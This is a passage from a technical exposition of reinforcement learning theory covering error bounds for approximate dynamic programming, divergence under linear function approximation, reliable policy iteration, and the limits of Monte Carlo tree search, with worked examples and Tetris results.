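The states are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In state 1 the agent stays forever with a reward of 0. In any other state i, it can move to state i − 1 for a reward of 0 or stay and take a penalty of 2ε(γ − γ^i)/(1 − γ). It should always move, so v* is 0 in every state. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the penalties in states 2, 3 and 4 are 1.8, 3.42 and 4.88.

Value iteration starts from the correct values. In round 1, the errors are −1 in state 1 and +1 in state 2. The estimated value of moving from state 2 is then 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9, and that of staying is −1.8 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.9. The actions tie, so the algorithm may choose to stay. In round 2, the errors are −1 in state 2 and +1 in state 3, which makes the computed values −1.9 in state 2 and 1.9 in state 3. Moving from state 3 and staying there then both have an estimated value of −1.71. The errors add up because each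 round's new errors occur one state further along, in the states that the earlier errors have just reached.

| Round | State in which the policy stays | Penalty per step | Loss in that state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 18 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.42 | 34 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.88 | 49 |
| 10 | 10 | 11.0 | 110 |
| limit | – | 18 | 180 |

The limit is exactly 2γε/(1 − γ)², so the bound can't be improved without assuming more about the problem or the errors. The example requires errors that shift as the algorithm proceeds and have the right sign in the right two states at every iteration. A fitted network has no particular reason to produce such errors, so typical losses should be much smaller. But its errors aren't independent noise either, and the theorem doesn't show how far they are from the worst case.

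### Cycling through recent policies

Changing the policy the agent follows can lower the constant in the error bound. Scherrer and Lesner leave value iteration unchanged but keep the last ℓ greedy policies. The agent takes its first action from the newest policy, its second from the one before, and so on through all ℓ, then starts again with the newest. The combined policy is non-stationary, meaning that its action depends on the time step as well as the state.

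This helps because value iteration computes v_k by applying T_k to v_(k−1), which came from applying T_(k−1) to v_(k−2), and so on. Apart from the errors, v_k is therefore the value of playing π_k once, then π_(k−1) once, and so on back through the rounds, rather than the value of playing π_k forever. The cycle follows that plan for ℓ steps before departing from it.

The proof is short. Let L be the long-run loss of the cycle. The values T v_(k−1) are within γε/(1 − γ) of v*. They differ from the value of the cycle by at most the errors of the intermediate rounds, (γ + … + γ^(ℓ−1))ε, plus γ^ℓ times the difference that remains after ℓ steps, which is at most ε/(1 − γ) + L. Collecting terms gives

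L ≤ 2γε / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ^ℓ)).

For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, with values again between 0 and 100, the guarantee improves quickly:

| Policies in the cycle, ℓ | Guaranteed loss at most |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 198 |
| 2 | 99 |
| 10 | 21 |
| 100 | 3.1 |
| unlimited | 1.98 |

In the example with numbered states, a cycle of two policies is enough to reduce the loss from nearly 180 to less than 18. The newest policy keeps the agent in the bad state for one step, at a penalty of less than 18, and the older one then moves it out.

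Lesner and Scherrer extended the method to every m by evaluating the whole cycle of policies instead of the newest one. The error bound is the same as for value iteration, and for each ℓ they built a problem where the error reaches it. The method must store ℓ policies. A cycle of about 1/(1 − γ) policies gives most of the improvement, which at γ = 0.99 means storing about 100 policies, or 100 sets of network weights.

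A simpler scheme has a similar guarantee. It cuts the problem off after a large number of steps, solves it backwards from the end, and stores a separate policy for each number of steps remaining, because the best action in a problem with a deadline depends on the time left.

A better guarantee doesn't always mean better play, because a long cycle mixes in older, worse policies when the policies are still improving quickly. Scherrer and Lesner note that a version of policy iteration that cycles through all policies since the start isn't guaranteed to improve steadily, even without errors.

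### Average errors and concentrability

All these bounds require the error to be small in every state, but regression only minimises the average error over the training states. In the two-state problem, suppose training samples only s1 and learns the values (9, 0). The average error is zero, since 9 is correct for s1, but the greedy policy stays in s1 and changes in s2, which loses 9 in each state.

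A bound based on average errors must therefore compare the states the program trains on with the states it can reach. Let μ be the training distribution and ρ the distribution of starting states for which the loss matters. In its simplest form, the concentrability coefficient c(j) is the largest value of

(probability of being in state s after j steps) / μ(s)

over all states s and all ways of choosing a policy for each of the j steps, starting from ρ. If c(j) = 10, no sequence of policies makes any state more than ten times as likely after j steps as it is in training. An average error of ε under μ can then become an average error of at most 10ε after j steps.

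Scherrer and colleagues insert these coefficients into the round-by-round form of the bound. The average loss from ρ is, in the long run, at most

(2γ C_1 ε + C_0 δ) / (1 − γ)²,

where ε and δ are now average errors under μ. C_1 is a weighted average of c(1), c(2), … with weights proportional to j γ^j, and C_0 is a similar average that includes c(0). The method goes back to Rémi Munos, and *Fitted Q-Iteration with Continuous Actions and Adaptive Data* (2026) still uses his state-by-state inequality. Scherrer and colleagues also give versions in which the coefficients are smaller but the errors must be small in a norm that penalises large errors more heavily.

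In the two-state problem, a policy can bring the agent to either state with certainty. If 90% of the training samples come from s1 and 10% from s2, every c(j) with j ≥ 1 is 1/0.1 = 10. An even split lowers each coefficient to 2. If training never samples s2, the coefficients are infinite, which is consistent with the failure above.

c(j) is infinite whenever some sequence of policies can reach, with positive probability, a set of states that training has zero probability of sampling. This happens easily in deterministic problems with continuous states. For example, a robot arm that starts from a known position is in one exact position after j steps, and a smooth training distribution gives any single position probability zero. C_1 can be infinite even when every c(j) is finite, if the coefficients grow by a factor of 1/γ or more at each step.

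Deterministic problems with many states are nearly as bad. If the agent can reach n different states in j steps from a fixed start, at least one of them has probability 1/n or less under the training distribution, so c(j) is at least n. With 30 moves per position and no two move sequences leading to the same position, c(5) is at least 24 million. The coefficients are small mainly in problems where random transitions spread the agent over many states whatever actions it takes.

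This makes the bound nearly uninformative for a board game, although the definition is also very pessimistic because it covers every possible sequence of policies, including ones the algorithm would never produce. Conservative policy iteration, which moves only a small part of the way towards each new policy, needs a milder condition. According to *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2013), its constant depends only on the mismatch between the training states and, roughly, the states an optimal policy visits. An expert may be able to supply such states. Since a small factor doesn't help when it multiplies an infinite coefficient, *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* (2014) compares several algorithms by the constants they need.

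### Three implementations

Scherrer and colleagues turned the scheme into three learning algorithms. Each samples N starting states or state–action pairs from μ and uses rollouts of about m steps.

The first fits v_k to truncated rollouts of the greedy policy. To find each greedy action, it simulates every action M times, so with A actions it needs Nm(MA + 1) simulated transitions per round. The improvement error δ comes from the limited number of these simulations.

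The second fits action values, one number per state–action pair. The greedy action is the one with the highest stored value, so δ is zero and a round takes only Nm transitions, but the regression has to learn a larger function. With a fixed total budget, more rounds reduce the initial error further but leave fewer samples for each round.

The third, classification-based modified policy iteration, represents the policy separately from the values. Each round works as follows:

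1. From each of N states, follow the current policy for m steps and add the old value of the state reached. Fit the new value function to these totals.
2. From each of N′ states, try every action, follow the current policy for m more steps, and again add the old value of the state reached. Repeat this M times and average the totals.
3. Choose the policy, from a fixed class, whose actions fall short of the best estimated action by the least on average.

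The last step is a classification problem in which each state's label is its best action and each mistake is weighted by the value it loses. A round takes Nm + MAN′(m + 1) transitions. With N = N′ = 1,000 states, A = 10 actions, m = 5 and M = 1, it takes 65,000 transitions, compared with 55,000 for fitted values and 5,000 for fitted action values.

### The rollout length under a fixed budget

In the classification-based algorithm, m affects the guarantee directly. The classifier learns from rollouts, so the fitted values influence the policy only through the last state of each rollout, where the discount has already reduced them. With errors measured in every state, the long-run bound becomes

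(2γ^(m+1) ε + δ) / (1 − γ)².

Longer rollouts also take more transitions, which leaves fewer training states. For a fixed budget per round, split equally between the two fits, Scherrer and colleagues derive a loss of the order

γ^m (value error + √(m / budget)) + policy error + √(A m M / budget).

The value error and the policy error would remain even with unlimited data. The last term is the classifier's sampling error. It grows with M, the number of rollouts per action, so it is better to use one rollout per action and more states. In the experiments, M = 1 almost always worked best.

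The table gives the values of the terms that depend on m for γ = 0.9, ten actions, M = 1 and a budget of 100,000 transitions. It omits constants and logarithms and holds the value error fixed across m.

| m | States for the classifier | Value error 1 | Value error 0.1 | Value error 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2,500 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.022 |
| 5 | 833 | 0.62 | 0.086 | 0.032 |
| 10 | 455 | 0.38 | 0.070 | 0.039 |
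| 20 | 238 | 0.17 | 0.059 | 0.048 |
| 50 | 98 | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.071 |

Rollouts should be long when the value function is poor, and short but run from many states when it is good. Only this general pattern is informative, because the error bound is too loose for its numerical value to be useful. With nine features and a million sampled states, one of the omitted sampling terms alone is 0.87 times the largest possible value, even before the division by (1 − γ)².

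The pattern did appear in Mountain Car, a standard test in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Scherrer and colleagues gave each method 4,000 transitions per round and averaged over 1,000 runs. With a value function built from nine local features, most rollout lengths produced good policies, which reached the goal in about 50 steps. With only four features, rollouts of one or two steps were too short, and m = 10 worked best. Results were worse at m = 20 because the budget then covered only about 63 states. With the same four features, the method that fits action values and has no separate policy took about 70 steps to reach the goal.

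### Tetris

Tetris was a harder test, and dynamic programming had done embarrassingly badly on it. Pieces of seven shapes fall onto a board 10 columns wide and 20 rows high, and full rows disappear. The score is the average number of rows removed per game. The board has about 10^60 possible configurations, each piece has at most 32 placements, and in this version the player sees only the current piece.

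Gabillon, Ghavamzadeh and Scherrer review earlier scores in *Approximate Dynamic Programming Finally Performs Well in the Game of Tetris*. With two features, approximate value iteration removed 30 to 40 rows. The λ-policy iteration of Bertsekas and Ioffe, with 22 features, removed 3,200 rows, and 4,000 after Scherrer corrected a programming error. A controller with six features and hand-chosen weights removed about 5 million.

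The cross-entropy method did even better in Tetris, without learning a value function. It draws random sets of feature weights, plays games with each set, and draws the next sets from near the best ones. It cleared 350,000 rows with the same 22 features as λ-policy iteration, and about 35 million with nine better features. Gabillon and colleagues conjectured that good Tetris policies are easier to represent than their value functions, which would favour the classification-based algorithm.

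They gave its policy the nine good features and its value function a few more, based on column height. The training boards came from games played by a strong existing controller, thinned so that high and low stacks appeared in more equal numbers. This thinning improved the results considerably, as one would expect from the concentrability coefficients. The table gives averages over 100 runs, taken from the 2015 paper. Direct policy iteration is the same algorithm without a value function, so its rollouts stop after m steps.

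| Method | Rows removed, 10 × 10 board | Rows removed, 10 × 20 board |
| --- | --- | --- |
| λ-policy iteration | 400 | 2,500 |
| Cross-entropy | 3,000 | 20 million |
| Direct policy iteration | 3,400 | 12 million |
| Classification-based modified policy iteration | 4,200 | 20 million |

On the small board, the classification-based algorithm used 80 million transitions and the cross-entropy method used 65 million. The classification-based algorithm did best with a rollout length of m = 5, which allowed about 42,000 training boards per round. Gabillon and colleagues had earlier reported a best average of 4,300 at m = 2, so the exact length doesn't seem to matter much. Direct policy iteration did poorly at m = 1, where the full algorithm already did well, so the value function makes up for short rollouts. At m = 20, there were too few training boards.

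On the large board, the classification-based algorithm performed as well as the cross-entropy method while using 256 million transitions instead of 1.7 billion. It needs fewer because it can compare candidate policies on stored rollouts, while the cross-entropy method has to play whole games with each candidate. However, the count excludes the transitions used to produce the controller that supplied the training boards. Earlier work had produced that controller with the cross-entropy method.

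The best policy from all the runs removed an average of 51 million rows over 10,000 games, a record at the time, compared with 36 million for the best previous cross-entropy policy. Scherrer and colleagues observed that their algorithm varied more from run to run, which helps explain how its best policy could score higher even though the two algorithms' averages were equal.

The results fit the conjecture about policies, but they are a weaker test of the error bounds. Direct policy iteration has no value function and still did far better than λ-policy iteration, so most of the improvement came from representing the policy directly. Adding a value function brought no significant gain with the 22 older features. The Tetris experiments also use no discounting (γ = 1), so the factor γ^m does not shrink as m grows, 1/(1 − γ)² is infinite, and the theory gives no guarantee for the program that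 set the record.

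## Function approximation and the risk of divergence

The bounds for approximate modified policy iteration assume an evaluation error of at most ε in every round, but they don't guarantee that such an ε exists. A program that fits a function to targets computed from its own earlier estimates may make larger errors as the estimates grow, and these errors can make the estimates grow further. This can happen even when the function has a single weight, but not with an exact table, where modified policy iteration converges from any starting estimate.

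### Search, rollout and a linear fit

Winnicki, Lubars and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Lookahead and Approximate Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the simplest kind of fit. Each state has d features, which are fixed numbers that describe it, and its estimated value is a weighted sum of them. A round has three steps:

1. Improvement: let π be h-greedy with respect to v_k, up to an improvement error δ.
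2. Rollout: in each of a sample of states, compute the target (T_π)^m T^(h−1) v_k, possibly with some noise.
3. Fit: choose the weights that minimise the sum of squared differences between values and targets over the sampled states. These weights define v_(k+1) in every state.

The first two steps are the search-value update of Efroni and colleagues. The analysis assumes that the sampled states' features differ enough to determine all d weights.

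### Two states and one weight

Winnicki and colleagues show with a two-state counterexample that the values can diverge. With rewards of 0 and 1, their counterexample is the two-state problem used throughout. State s1 has the feature 2 and s2 has the feature 1, so a weight θ produces the values (2θ, θ), and h = 1.

Any positive θ ranks s1 above s2, which is the wrong way round. The greedy policy therefore stays in s1 and changes in s2, and every rollout ends in s1. The targets are 2γ^m θ for s1 and 1 + 2γ^m θ for s2. Fitting both by least squares gives

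new θ = (2 × target for s1 + target for s2) / 5 = 0.2 + 1.2γ^m θ.

The weight grows without limit if 1.2γ^m exceeds 1. The table starts from θ = 1 and uses γ = 0.99, for which no policy can have a value above 100.

| Rollout length m | Multiplier 1.2γ^m | Estimated value of s1 after 100 rounds | In the long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.188 | 125 million | diverges |
| 10 | 1.085 | 24,000 | diverges |
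| 18 | 1.001 | 45 | diverges |
| 19 | 0.991 | 28 | 46.5 |
| 50 | 0.726 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

With m = 10, the fitted value of s2 misses its target by 0.8 + 0.72θ. This error grows linearly with the weight θ, so no fixed ε bounds it in every round.

Longer rollouts stabilise the weight but don't improve the policy. At m = 19 the values settle, but s1 still has a higher value than s2, so the agent never leaves the worst policy, which loses 99 in each state. Even rollouts of unlimited length leave θ at 0.2 and the policy unchanged.

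Two-step lookahead, by contrast, always finds the optimal policy in this problem, as seen earlier. But the weight now grows by a factor of 1.2γ^(m+1) per round, so the values diverge with m = 10. In exact arithmetic, this would not affect the policy. On a computer with standard double-precision numbers, the values pass 10^16 after about 440 rounds, and adding the reward of 1 to a number of that size no longer changes it. The program then loses the ranking that made the policy optimal. Winnicki and colleagues likewise describe the danger as numerical instability, since the true value of a policy is always bounded.

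### The amplification factor

The fit causes the growth. If both targets are 1, the fitted weight is 3/5 and the fitted values are 1.2 and 0.6, so the value of s1 overshoots its target by 20%. The amplification factor F of a fit is the largest fitted value, in any state, that targets between −1 and 1 can produce. In the example, F is 6/5. It depends on the features and on which states the program samples, but not on the rewards. F is 1 for a table if the program samples every state. It is also 1 for state aggregation, which gives all states in a group the average of the group's targets.

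The rollout and the search shrink old errors, and the fit can enlarge them again. To see which effect wins, let e_k be the sup-norm distance between the fitted values v_k and the true value of the policy π that produced them. Since the fit is linear, this distance has three sources:

- **Old values.** The target differs from v_π by at most γ^m ‖T^(h−1) v_(k−1) − v_π‖, which the fit can multiply by F.
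- **Misfit.** Even with v_π itself as the target, the features may be unable to represent it. Let ν be the largest error this causes for any policy the algorithm produces.
- **Noise.** Noise of at most ω in the targets adds at most Fω.

To bound the contribution from old values, go from T^(h−1) v_(k−1) to v_π by way of v*. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then v* and the value of any policy differ by at most 1/(1 − γ). By contraction, T^(h−1) v_(k−1) is within γ^(h−1) (e_(k−1) + 1/(1 − γ)) of v*. Collecting terms gives

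e_k ≤ F γ^(m+h−1) e_(k−1) + τ, where τ = F(γ^m + γ^(m+h−1))/(1 − γ) + ν + Fω.

The errors stay bounded if the multiplier F γ^(m+h−1) is below 1, which means that

m + h − 1 > log F / log(1/γ).

For F = 6/5 and γ = 0.99, the right side is 18.1, so m + h − 1 must be at least 19. No weaker condition on these three quantities works for every problem, because the weight in the two-state problem diverges whenever m and h violate this one.

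Search depth counts towards the condition only because the rollout bootstraps from the values computed by the search. If it bootstraps from the old values instead, the condition given by Winnicki and colleagues requires the rollout length m alone to exceed log F / log(1/γ).

Rollout and lookahead contribute equally to stability, but rollout takes less computation, so stability alone favors long rollouts over deep search. Deep search has to be justified by the quality of the resulting policy.

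### Transient and lasting error

When the condition holds, the theorem of Winnicki and colleagues bounds the loss of the policy in round k by the sum of two parts. The transient part is

[γ^(hk) + 2γ^h k q^(k−1) e_0] / (1 − γ),

where q is the larger of γ^h and F γ^(m+h−1). It vanishes as k grows. The lasting part has the same form as the bound for search-value backups,

(2γ^h ε + δ) / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ^h)), now with ε = τ / (1 − F γ^(m+h−1)).

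The theorem derives ε from the features and the algorithm's settings instead of assuming it. Longer rollouts reduce the first term of τ but not the misfit ν, while deeper lookahead also reduces the effect of the misfit.

The theorem can overstate the lasting part of the loss. For an exact table without noise, F = 1 and ν = ω = 0, and the values converge to v*, but τ is still positive. With γ = 0.9, h = 5 and m = 10, the theorem allows a lasting loss of 216, although no policy can lose more than 10. The bound is not useful until m reaches 37. The proof measures errors from v_π, so it counts the unfinished part of every rollout as an error and assumes the worst possible policy when bounding it. The bound for search-value backups measures errors from the target instead, and is zero in this case.

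Programs usually take some gradient steps from the old weights rather than solving the least-squares problem exactly. A second theorem covers this version if the step size is small enough, the number of steps is large enough and

m + h − 1 > log(2F) / log(1/γ).

The required number of gradient steps grows only logarithmically with the number of states, and with more steps the lasting error approaches that of the exact fit. In the two-state problem, the condition now requires m + h − 1 to be at least 88 instead of 19.

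The extra factor of 2 is probably an artifact of the proof. With one weight, a few gradient steps move θ some fraction c of the way to its new target. When h = 1, this multiplies θ by 1 + c(1.2γ^m − 1), which is greater than 1 exactly when 1.2γ^m is greater than 1. So taking fewer gradient steps slows the divergence in this example, but neither causes nor prevents it.

### How large the factor is in practice

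Winnicki and colleagues measured F on a 25 × 25 grid with γ = 0.9, averaging over 20 random samples of states. The designed features were a cell's two coordinates, its distance from the goal and a constant.

| Features | Average F | m + h − 1 needed at γ = 0.9 | The same F at γ = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 30.22 | 33 | 340 |
| Designed | 16.29 | 27 | 278 |
| One per state (a table) | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |

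The random features often did need more than 30 steps of lookahead or rollout. The designed features needed far fewer than 27, so the condition is sufficient but often not necessary. Some of the gap may come from how the experiment counted divergence. A run counted as divergent only if its error exceeded 100,000 after 30 rounds, which takes growth of roughly 36% per round from a starting error of 10. The two-state problem with m = 10 and γ = 0.99 would have counted as stable. As the theorem predicts, the final policies improved with h, while increasing m stopped helping beyond a certain point.

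The choice of sampled states can matter as much as the features. In the two-state problem, sampling only s1 gives F = 1, and the values cannot diverge for any m. Sampling only s2 gives F = 2, which raises the threshold from 19 to 69. Either sample determines the single weight, so both satisfy the exploration assumption.

*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) shows that, for any set of d features, a well-chosen weighted sample of about 4d log log d + 16 points keeps the amplification of least squares to at most √(2d). For the four designed features, the amplification would be at most 2.8 instead of 16.29, which would lower the threshold on the grid from 27 to 10. F enters the condition only through its logarithm, so even a million features would need m + h − 1 of about 720 at γ = 0.99. However, finding such a sample requires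 a pass over all the feature vectors, which is impossible for the positions of a large game.

Careful sampling cannot remove the misfit. Lattimore and colleagues also prove that for some sets of 1,000 features, it takes more than 10^13 queries to find an action whose value is within twice the misfit of the best action's value. Accepting an error of about √d times the misfit reduces the number of queries to a few thousand.

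### The role of bootstrapping

The instability can occur even when evaluating a single fixed policy. Lim and Lee (2025) study this case in *Analysis of Off-Policy n-Step TD-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* and find the same kind of condition, that F γ^m must be below 1. One of their examples has features 1 and 3 and a policy that always moves to the second state. Its amplification factor is again 6/5, so one-step evaluation diverges at γ = 0.99. For a fixed policy, they also obtain a sharper bound on the lasting error, ν/(1 − F γ^m), which is zero for a table.

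Such failures arise from combining function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning, which researchers call the deadly triad. Off-policy learning means training on states in different proportions from those in which the policy visits them. If the training proportions match the policy's long-run visits, the m-step update with linear features is a contraction with factor γ^m in a norm weighted by those visits. In the two-state problem, the policy ends up in s1 and stays there, so matching proportions would put all the weight on s1, the sample with F = 1. However, the contraction result holds for a fixed policy, and policy iteration keeps changing the policy.

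Another remedy is to stop bootstrapping. *Policy Mirror Descent with Lookahead* (2024) fits a linear function of the features to lookahead values estimated from Monte Carlo rollouts of the current policy, so the old fitted values never enter the targets. Its guarantee needs no threshold on m + h, and the error that remains grows only with √d. But it assumes that the features can nearly represent the lookahead values of every policy. With A actions and M samples of each, the search also takes on the order of (MA)^h operations per round. For M = A = 10 and h = 3, that is about a million.

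### Neural networks

None of these theorems covers a neural network trained by gradient descent. The output of a trained network is not a fixed linear function of its targets, so it has no single amplification factor. Winnicki and colleagues suggest a possible connection through the neural tangent kernel, a theory in which some networks behave during training like linear models with fixed features, but they leave it to future work. *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* (2023) points out that matching the training proportions to the policy does not always prevent divergence with nonlinear functions, as John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy showed with a counterexample in 1997.

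Divergence is possible, but the theory doesn't predict it for any particular network. Boige and colleagues' one-step program learned accurate values in Connect Four and Hex with almost no lookahead and no rollout. Board games are usually undiscounted, so log(1/γ) is zero and the condition above cannot hold for any finite m and h unless F is below 1. A useful guarantee for such games would have to rely on something else, such as every game ending.

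Winnicki (2024) reports in the thesis *The Role of Lookahead in Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that lookahead can also turn diverging algorithms into converging ones in two other classes, one based on Monte Carlo returns and one for two-player zero-sum games.

### Monotone policy iteration with function approximation

Eshwar and colleagues change the evaluation step instead of searching deeper. Their reliable policy iteration does not try to approximate v_π as closely as possible. It looks for values that are certain not to exceed v_π:

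1. Evaluation: among all functions v that the features or network can represent and that satisfy T_π v ≥ v ≥ v_k in every state, let v_(k+1) be the one farthest from v_k.
2. Improvement: let the new π be greedy with respect to v_(k+1).

The method is stated for action values, but the same argument holds for state values. If T_π v ≥ v, applying T_π repeatedly to v gives a nondecreasing sequence that converges to v_π, so v ≤ v_π. After the greedy step, T v_(k+1) ≥ T_π v_(k+1) ≥ v_(k+1), so v_(k+1) also satisfies the next round's constraints. The estimates therefore never fall and never exceed the true value of the current policy, so they converge. A policy that is greedy with respect to the limit v loses at most ‖T v − v‖/(1 − γ). With a table, the method is ordinary policy iteration.

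This rules out divergence for any class of functions if the program can solve the evaluation step exactly. The policy's true value may still fall from one round to the next, but never below the current estimate.

The constraints apply to every state, or every state–action pair for action values, and checking them requires a known model. The first estimate must satisfy T_π v ≥ v, which the program can arrange by subtracting a constant if one of the features is constant. The method can also get stuck. In the two-state problem with features 2 and 1, the constraint for s1 rules out every positive θ. If θ starts at a permitted negative value, the first round raises it to 0 and later rounds leave it there. The values can't diverge, but at (0, 0) they don't distinguish between the two states. Depending on how the program breaks ties, the policy is either optimal or the worst one, and the guarantee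 allows a loss of 100.

Eshwar and colleagues argue that it can be better for an algorithm to get stuck than to move to a worse policy. In their example, the agent can stay where it is for a reward of −1 per step, or jump, for a reward of −2, to a state that gives −10 per step forever. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, staying is worth −10 and jumping −92. The features force the estimate for jumping to be 15 more than twice the estimate for staying. If the agent is staying, an ordinary fit to the actions it takes correctly estimates the value of staying as −10, but this sets the estimate for jumping to −5, so the agent jumps. Reliable policy iteration, started from estimates of −57.5 for staying and −100 for jumping, finds no permitted change and keeps the correct policy.

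A conservative variant moves only part of the way to the greedy policy and has a lower bound on the new policy's value in each round. Under further assumptions, its loss after k rounds is at most a term proportional to 1/k plus a fixed error term. These assumptions include that the constrained estimates are always close to the true values and that every policy visits each state–action pair that an optimal policy visits with probability at least Δ. The constants are very large. With rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.9 and Δ = 0.01, the 1/k term takes 288 million rounds to fall to 1. If the estimates are within 0.01 of the true values, the fixed error term is about 1,700, although no policy can lose more than 10.

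In experiments on an inventory problem and a 50-state chain, both with linear features, reliable policy iteration had the best average final performance among the methods tested. On the chain, each method's result came from the best of ten random sets of features, so the chain results reflect performance with favourable features rather than typical ones.

For neural networks, Eshwar and colleagues replace the constraint T_π v ≥ v with a penalty for violating it and drop the requirement that values never fall. They added the penalty to DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous control, and tested it on five simulated robots with five runs per method. Average final performance was higher than plain DDPG's on all five robots, for example 320 against 200 on a walking task. The value estimates mostly stayed below the measured returns, while plain DDPG often overestimated them. *Reliable Policy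 Iteration* (2025), an earlier paper by the same group, found that a neural version learned near-optimal policies on two pole-balancing tasks across a range of network designs. The penalty is only a heuristic, because the program adjusts its strength to satisfy the constraint in about 75% of sampled cases, whereas the theorem requires it in all of them.

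## Monte Carlo tree search as an inexact improvement step

The guarantees for deeper lookahead assume a search of every line of play to a depth of h moves, with a single number, the improvement error δ, representing whatever the search misses. AlphaZero and MuZero, a later program that learns its own model of the environment, instead use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree one simulation at a time and uses most simulations to explore moves that already look good. Whether the theorems apply to these programs depends on how large δ is after a few hundred simulations.

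### One simulation at a time

Each simulation has four steps:

1. Selection: start at the root and follow the action with the highest score in each state, until the path leaves the tree.
2. Expansion: add the new state to the tree.
3. Leaf evaluation: estimate the value of the new state, by a rollout in early programs and by a value network in AlphaZero.
4. Backup: for every action on the path, add one to its visit count and include the return that followed it in its average value.

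The score has to balance actions with high averages against actions the search has hardly tried. The same problem arises for a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts, which researchers call a bandit problem. Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006), in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, treated every state in the tree as a separate bandit. In its basic form, their rule, UCT, gives action a the score

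q(a) + √(2 ln N / n(a)),

where q(a) is the action's average value, n(a) its visit count and N the total number of visits to all actions in that state. An untried action has an infinite score, so UCT tries every action once before it repeats any.

That is too expensive for Go, which has 362 actions on the full board. AlphaZero's rule, PUCT, uses a policy network that assigns each action a prior probability p(a):

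q(a) + c p(a) √N / (1 + n(a)),

with a constant c. An action with a low prior may now wait a long time for its first visit.

Consider a game that ends after two moves, with no discounting. The first move is L or R. After L, the player can choose a result of 0.5 or 0.4, and after R, a result of 0.9 or 0.1. The network gives L a prior of 0.6 and R a prior of 0.4, and it values the resulting positions at 0.5 and 0.3. Its priors for the second moves, in the same order as the results, are 0.7 and 0.3 after L, and 0.6 and 0.4 after R. Let c = 1, let untried actions have q = 0, and let ties go to the higher prior.

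| Simulation | Score of L | Score of R | First move | Value backed up | Average of L | Average of R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | L | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | L | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.57 | L | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.69 | L | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.80 | R | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 0.77 | 0.75 | L | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 0.79 | R | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
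| 8 | 0.76 | 0.95 | R | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Simulations 1 and 5 stop at the new positions and use the network's values. The others reach the end of the game. Simulation 7 is the first to reach the result of 0.9, and the search favors R from then on. R overtakes L in visits at simulation 11.

### Departures from an h-greedy search

A full two-step search of this game evaluates all four results and gives R a value of 0.9 and L a value of 0.5. After eight simulations, MCTS has reached two of them. Coverage is far more uneven in a large tree, where MCTS searches some lines many moves deep and others not at all, so no single depth h describes the search.

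The backed-up values also differ, because T takes a maximum while MCTS averages everything it has tried. The average for R is 0.7 because it still includes the network's early estimate of 0.3, and the average at the root is 0.575, although the position is worth 0.9. These averages estimate the value of the search's changing mixture of moves. Silver and Barreto therefore describe such a search as many small steps of policy evaluation and policy improvement, interleaved along each simulated path. For their search-value backups, Efroni and colleagues assume the maximised values T^(h−1) v, which MCTS approaches only as its visits concentrate on the best moves.

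AlphaZero derives its policy from the visit counts instead of the values. Jaldevik (2024), in *General Tree Evaluation for AlphaZero*, notes that this makes sense only for trees built in a certain way. A breadth-first search visits all moves equally often, so a policy based on its visit counts would be uniformly random however good its values were.

The example illustrates δ as the shortfall from the two-step search. After eight simulations, the most-visited move is L, which falls short by 0.4. A player that chooses moves in proportion to visits falls short by 0.25, and one that chooses the move with the highest average picks R and has no shortfall. After 11 simulations, the three shortfalls are 0, 0.18 and 0.

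### Convergence in the limit and the worst case

Kocsis and Szepesvári stated that, for a problem with h steps and exploration bonuses scaled up by h, UCT's average value at the root approaches the optimal value with an error of order (log N)/N after N simulations, and the probability of choosing a wrong action goes to zero. The proof works upwards from the leaves. The difficulty is that an action's payoffs drift as the search below it changes which actions it selects. If the drifting averages in one layer settle quickly enough, so do those in the layer above.

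The theorem guarantees very little at any finite number of simulations N. It bounds the probability of a wrong choice by a constant times N^(−x), with x = (ρ/2)(g/36)², where ρ is some positive constant and g is the gap between the best action and the next best. For g = 0.1, x is about 0.000004ρ.

In practice, UCT did much better. Kocsis and Szepesvári tested it on random two-player game trees, some with 2 moves per position and depth 20, others with 8 moves and depth 8. The number of simulations it needed grew roughly as the square root of the number of leaves. Alpha-beta search, a full search that skips irrelevant branches, scales the same way. Monte Carlo search with uniformly random moves levelled off at a substantial failure rate.

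But UCT performs terribly on some trees. In *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, Coquelin and Munos (2007) built a chain of D decisions where the agent can stop or continue at each one. Stopping at the first decision gives a reward of 1 − 1/D, stopping at the second gives 1 − 2/D, and so on down to 0 at the last, but continuing to the end gives 1. Until the search reaches the end, every reward it finds is lower than the reward for stopping one step earlier.

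Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, repaired an oversight in the original proof and extended it to AlphaZero's rule. To reach state d on the path that first finds the reward of 1, the search must prefer continuing to stopping, although continuing has a lower average by at least 1/D. The exploration bonus has to make up that difference. With equal priors, this requires

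visits to state d − 1 ≥ (visits to state d / (c′D))²,

where c′ is c times the prior of one half. Once the counts are large enough, each step back towards the root roughly squares them. With D = 20 and c = 4, the search needs more than 10^200 simulations to find the reward. A full binary tree of that depth has about a million leaves.

The slow search loses little reward in this chain, because stopping immediately already yields 0.95. But if we halve all the stopping rewards, the same argument shows that the search misses more than half of the achievable reward until it has run more than 10^19 simulations. So δ can be large for any practical number of simulations.

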